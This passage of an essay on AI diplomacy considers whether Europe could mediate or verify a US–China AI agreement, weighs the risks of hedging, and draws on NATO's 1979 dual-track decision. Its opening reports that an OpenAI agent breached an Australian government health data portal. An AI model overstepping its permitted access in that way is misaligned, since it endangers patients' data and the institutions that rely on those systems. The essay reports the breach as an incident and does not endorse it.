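European states are not part of the dialogue, although its failures could affect them. According to VOA, Australia found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the same happened to the Baltic state's hospitals, a message between Washington and Beijing would not help the doctors. European governments should ask both countries to warn any third country when an incident affects its systems. They could share incident information in return, because the EU's AI Act already requires developers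 of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU could also seek its own AI channel with China, as Australia did in November without leaving Pax Silica.

### Could Europe mediate?

The Centre for Future Generations sees a larger role for Europe. It argues that the United States and China would not trust each other's inspectors, so an agreement would need a third party with technical skill and a good reputation. Europe could develop the verification tools and host the institution that uses them, much as Vienna hosted Cold War negotiations and now hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency.

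A trusted third party is needed, but Europe is a doubtful candidate. Austria was neutral in the Cold War, whereas most EU countries today belong to NATO, the Netherlands blocks sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and the EU has joined Pax Silica. China would have good reason to see European inspectors as American allies. Washington might distrust them too, since the EU regulates American AI companies and sometimes fines American technology firms. The centre itself warns that the arrangement will succeed only if both powers accept it, and that Europe could appear to take sides.

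Europe's technical weakness matters less here because an inspector needs people who understand how developers train frontier models, not a frontier model of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute has many such people, but it is outside the EU.

So far, the United States and China have not needed a mediator to start talking. They may later need a place to meet and a method that both accept. Switzerland could provide the place, as it did in 2024, when Geneva hosted their first government talks on AI. Inspectors could come from several countries, including some that are close to neither side, and use tools that European laboratories had tested in public. If the tools' designs were open, Chinese and American engineers could look for hidden weaknesses themselves and would not have to trust Europe's good intentions.

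This is a smaller role than mediator, but European states can start on it now. The work would be useful even if the powers never signed a treaty, because a European government could use the same tools to check whether a foreign-owned data centre on its soil was being used as its owner had promised.

### Would hedging ruin an agreement?

Critics of hedging can point to Jervis's finding that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten their neighbours. At a naval conference in 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60% of its own strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan asked for 70%. A Japanese spokesman said the American demand made it look as if the United States wanted to keep the ability to attack. A European government that called its frontier model a defensive project could be just as surprised by China's reaction.

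Hedges can also outlast the danger that justified them. Companies that build data centres for an emergency will lobby to keep them, and ministers may find a new military use for a model they have already paid for. A state that is completely protected if an agreement fails may put less effort into making it succeed. Jervis thinks a state is in the best position when it would survive betrayal but still lose heavily in the long run if cooperation ended. This is an argument for Europe to keep backups and continue trading rather than try to make everything itself.

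The opposing argument starts from the fact that governments change, and a leader who makes a promise honestly can lose the next election. The American suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 came from an ally and gave European users no warning. In the example above, a state with no hedge would have to be more than two-thirds sure of its partner, and few European governments could honestly claim that much confidence in every power they depend on. Fear would then push them towards breaking an agreement early or refusing to sign one. Negele and colleagues treat protection and cooperation as parts of the same plan. They want the president of the European Commission to order a study of how Europe can remain sovereign while strengthening international stability.

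#### The precedent of 1979

NATO once tried to arm and negotiate at the same time. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would place 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983 and offer talks to limit such weapons on both sides.

For years this looked like a failure. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans protested against the missiles. When the first ones arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders feared a NATO exercise that month was cover for a real attack, though others doubt that war was close. Talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges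 of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, with inspectors watching.

Supporters of hedging say that Moscow gave up its missiles because NATO had some to trade. Sceptics give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. NATO's missiles and Gorbachev were probably both necessary. His predecessors faced the same American missiles and refused a deal, but without those missiles Gorbachev would have had much less to gain from one. The case shows that a threatening hedge doesn't always prevent an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence that such a hedge produces one. The years before the agreement were also dangerous.

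The parallel with AI is loose. Inspectors could count missiles and watch factory gates, but a stolen model fits on a pocket-sized drive. NATO's hedge relied on the United States, whereas a European state now also has to plan for American coercion. Europe also has no frontier model it could offer to give up. Its nearest equivalent is control over chipmaking machines, and it has already used much of that leverage against China.

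Speed may be the most important difference. Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty. If the length of tasks that AI can handle kept doubling every four months, it would double 24 times in eight years. The trend probably won't continue for that long, but an AI agreement that took even two years to negotiate could be out of date by the time the parties signed it. The agreement would need limits that adjust automatically, or a standing group with the power to revise them.

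European governments could still use the 1979 method for the few hedges that a rival would fear. They would announce the measure, its start date and what the other side can do to prevent it. For example, they might tell Washington that they will pay for a European frontier model from 2028 unless the United States grants their hospitals, cyber agencies and armed forces a standing licence to use American AI. The threat would be credible only if they had already set aside the money and secured the chips.

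A government does not need a rival's agreement to take precautions that threaten no one. It can install backups, fix flaws in its software and train staff to work by hand while it negotiates. It should continue after signing, because agreements can collapse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.
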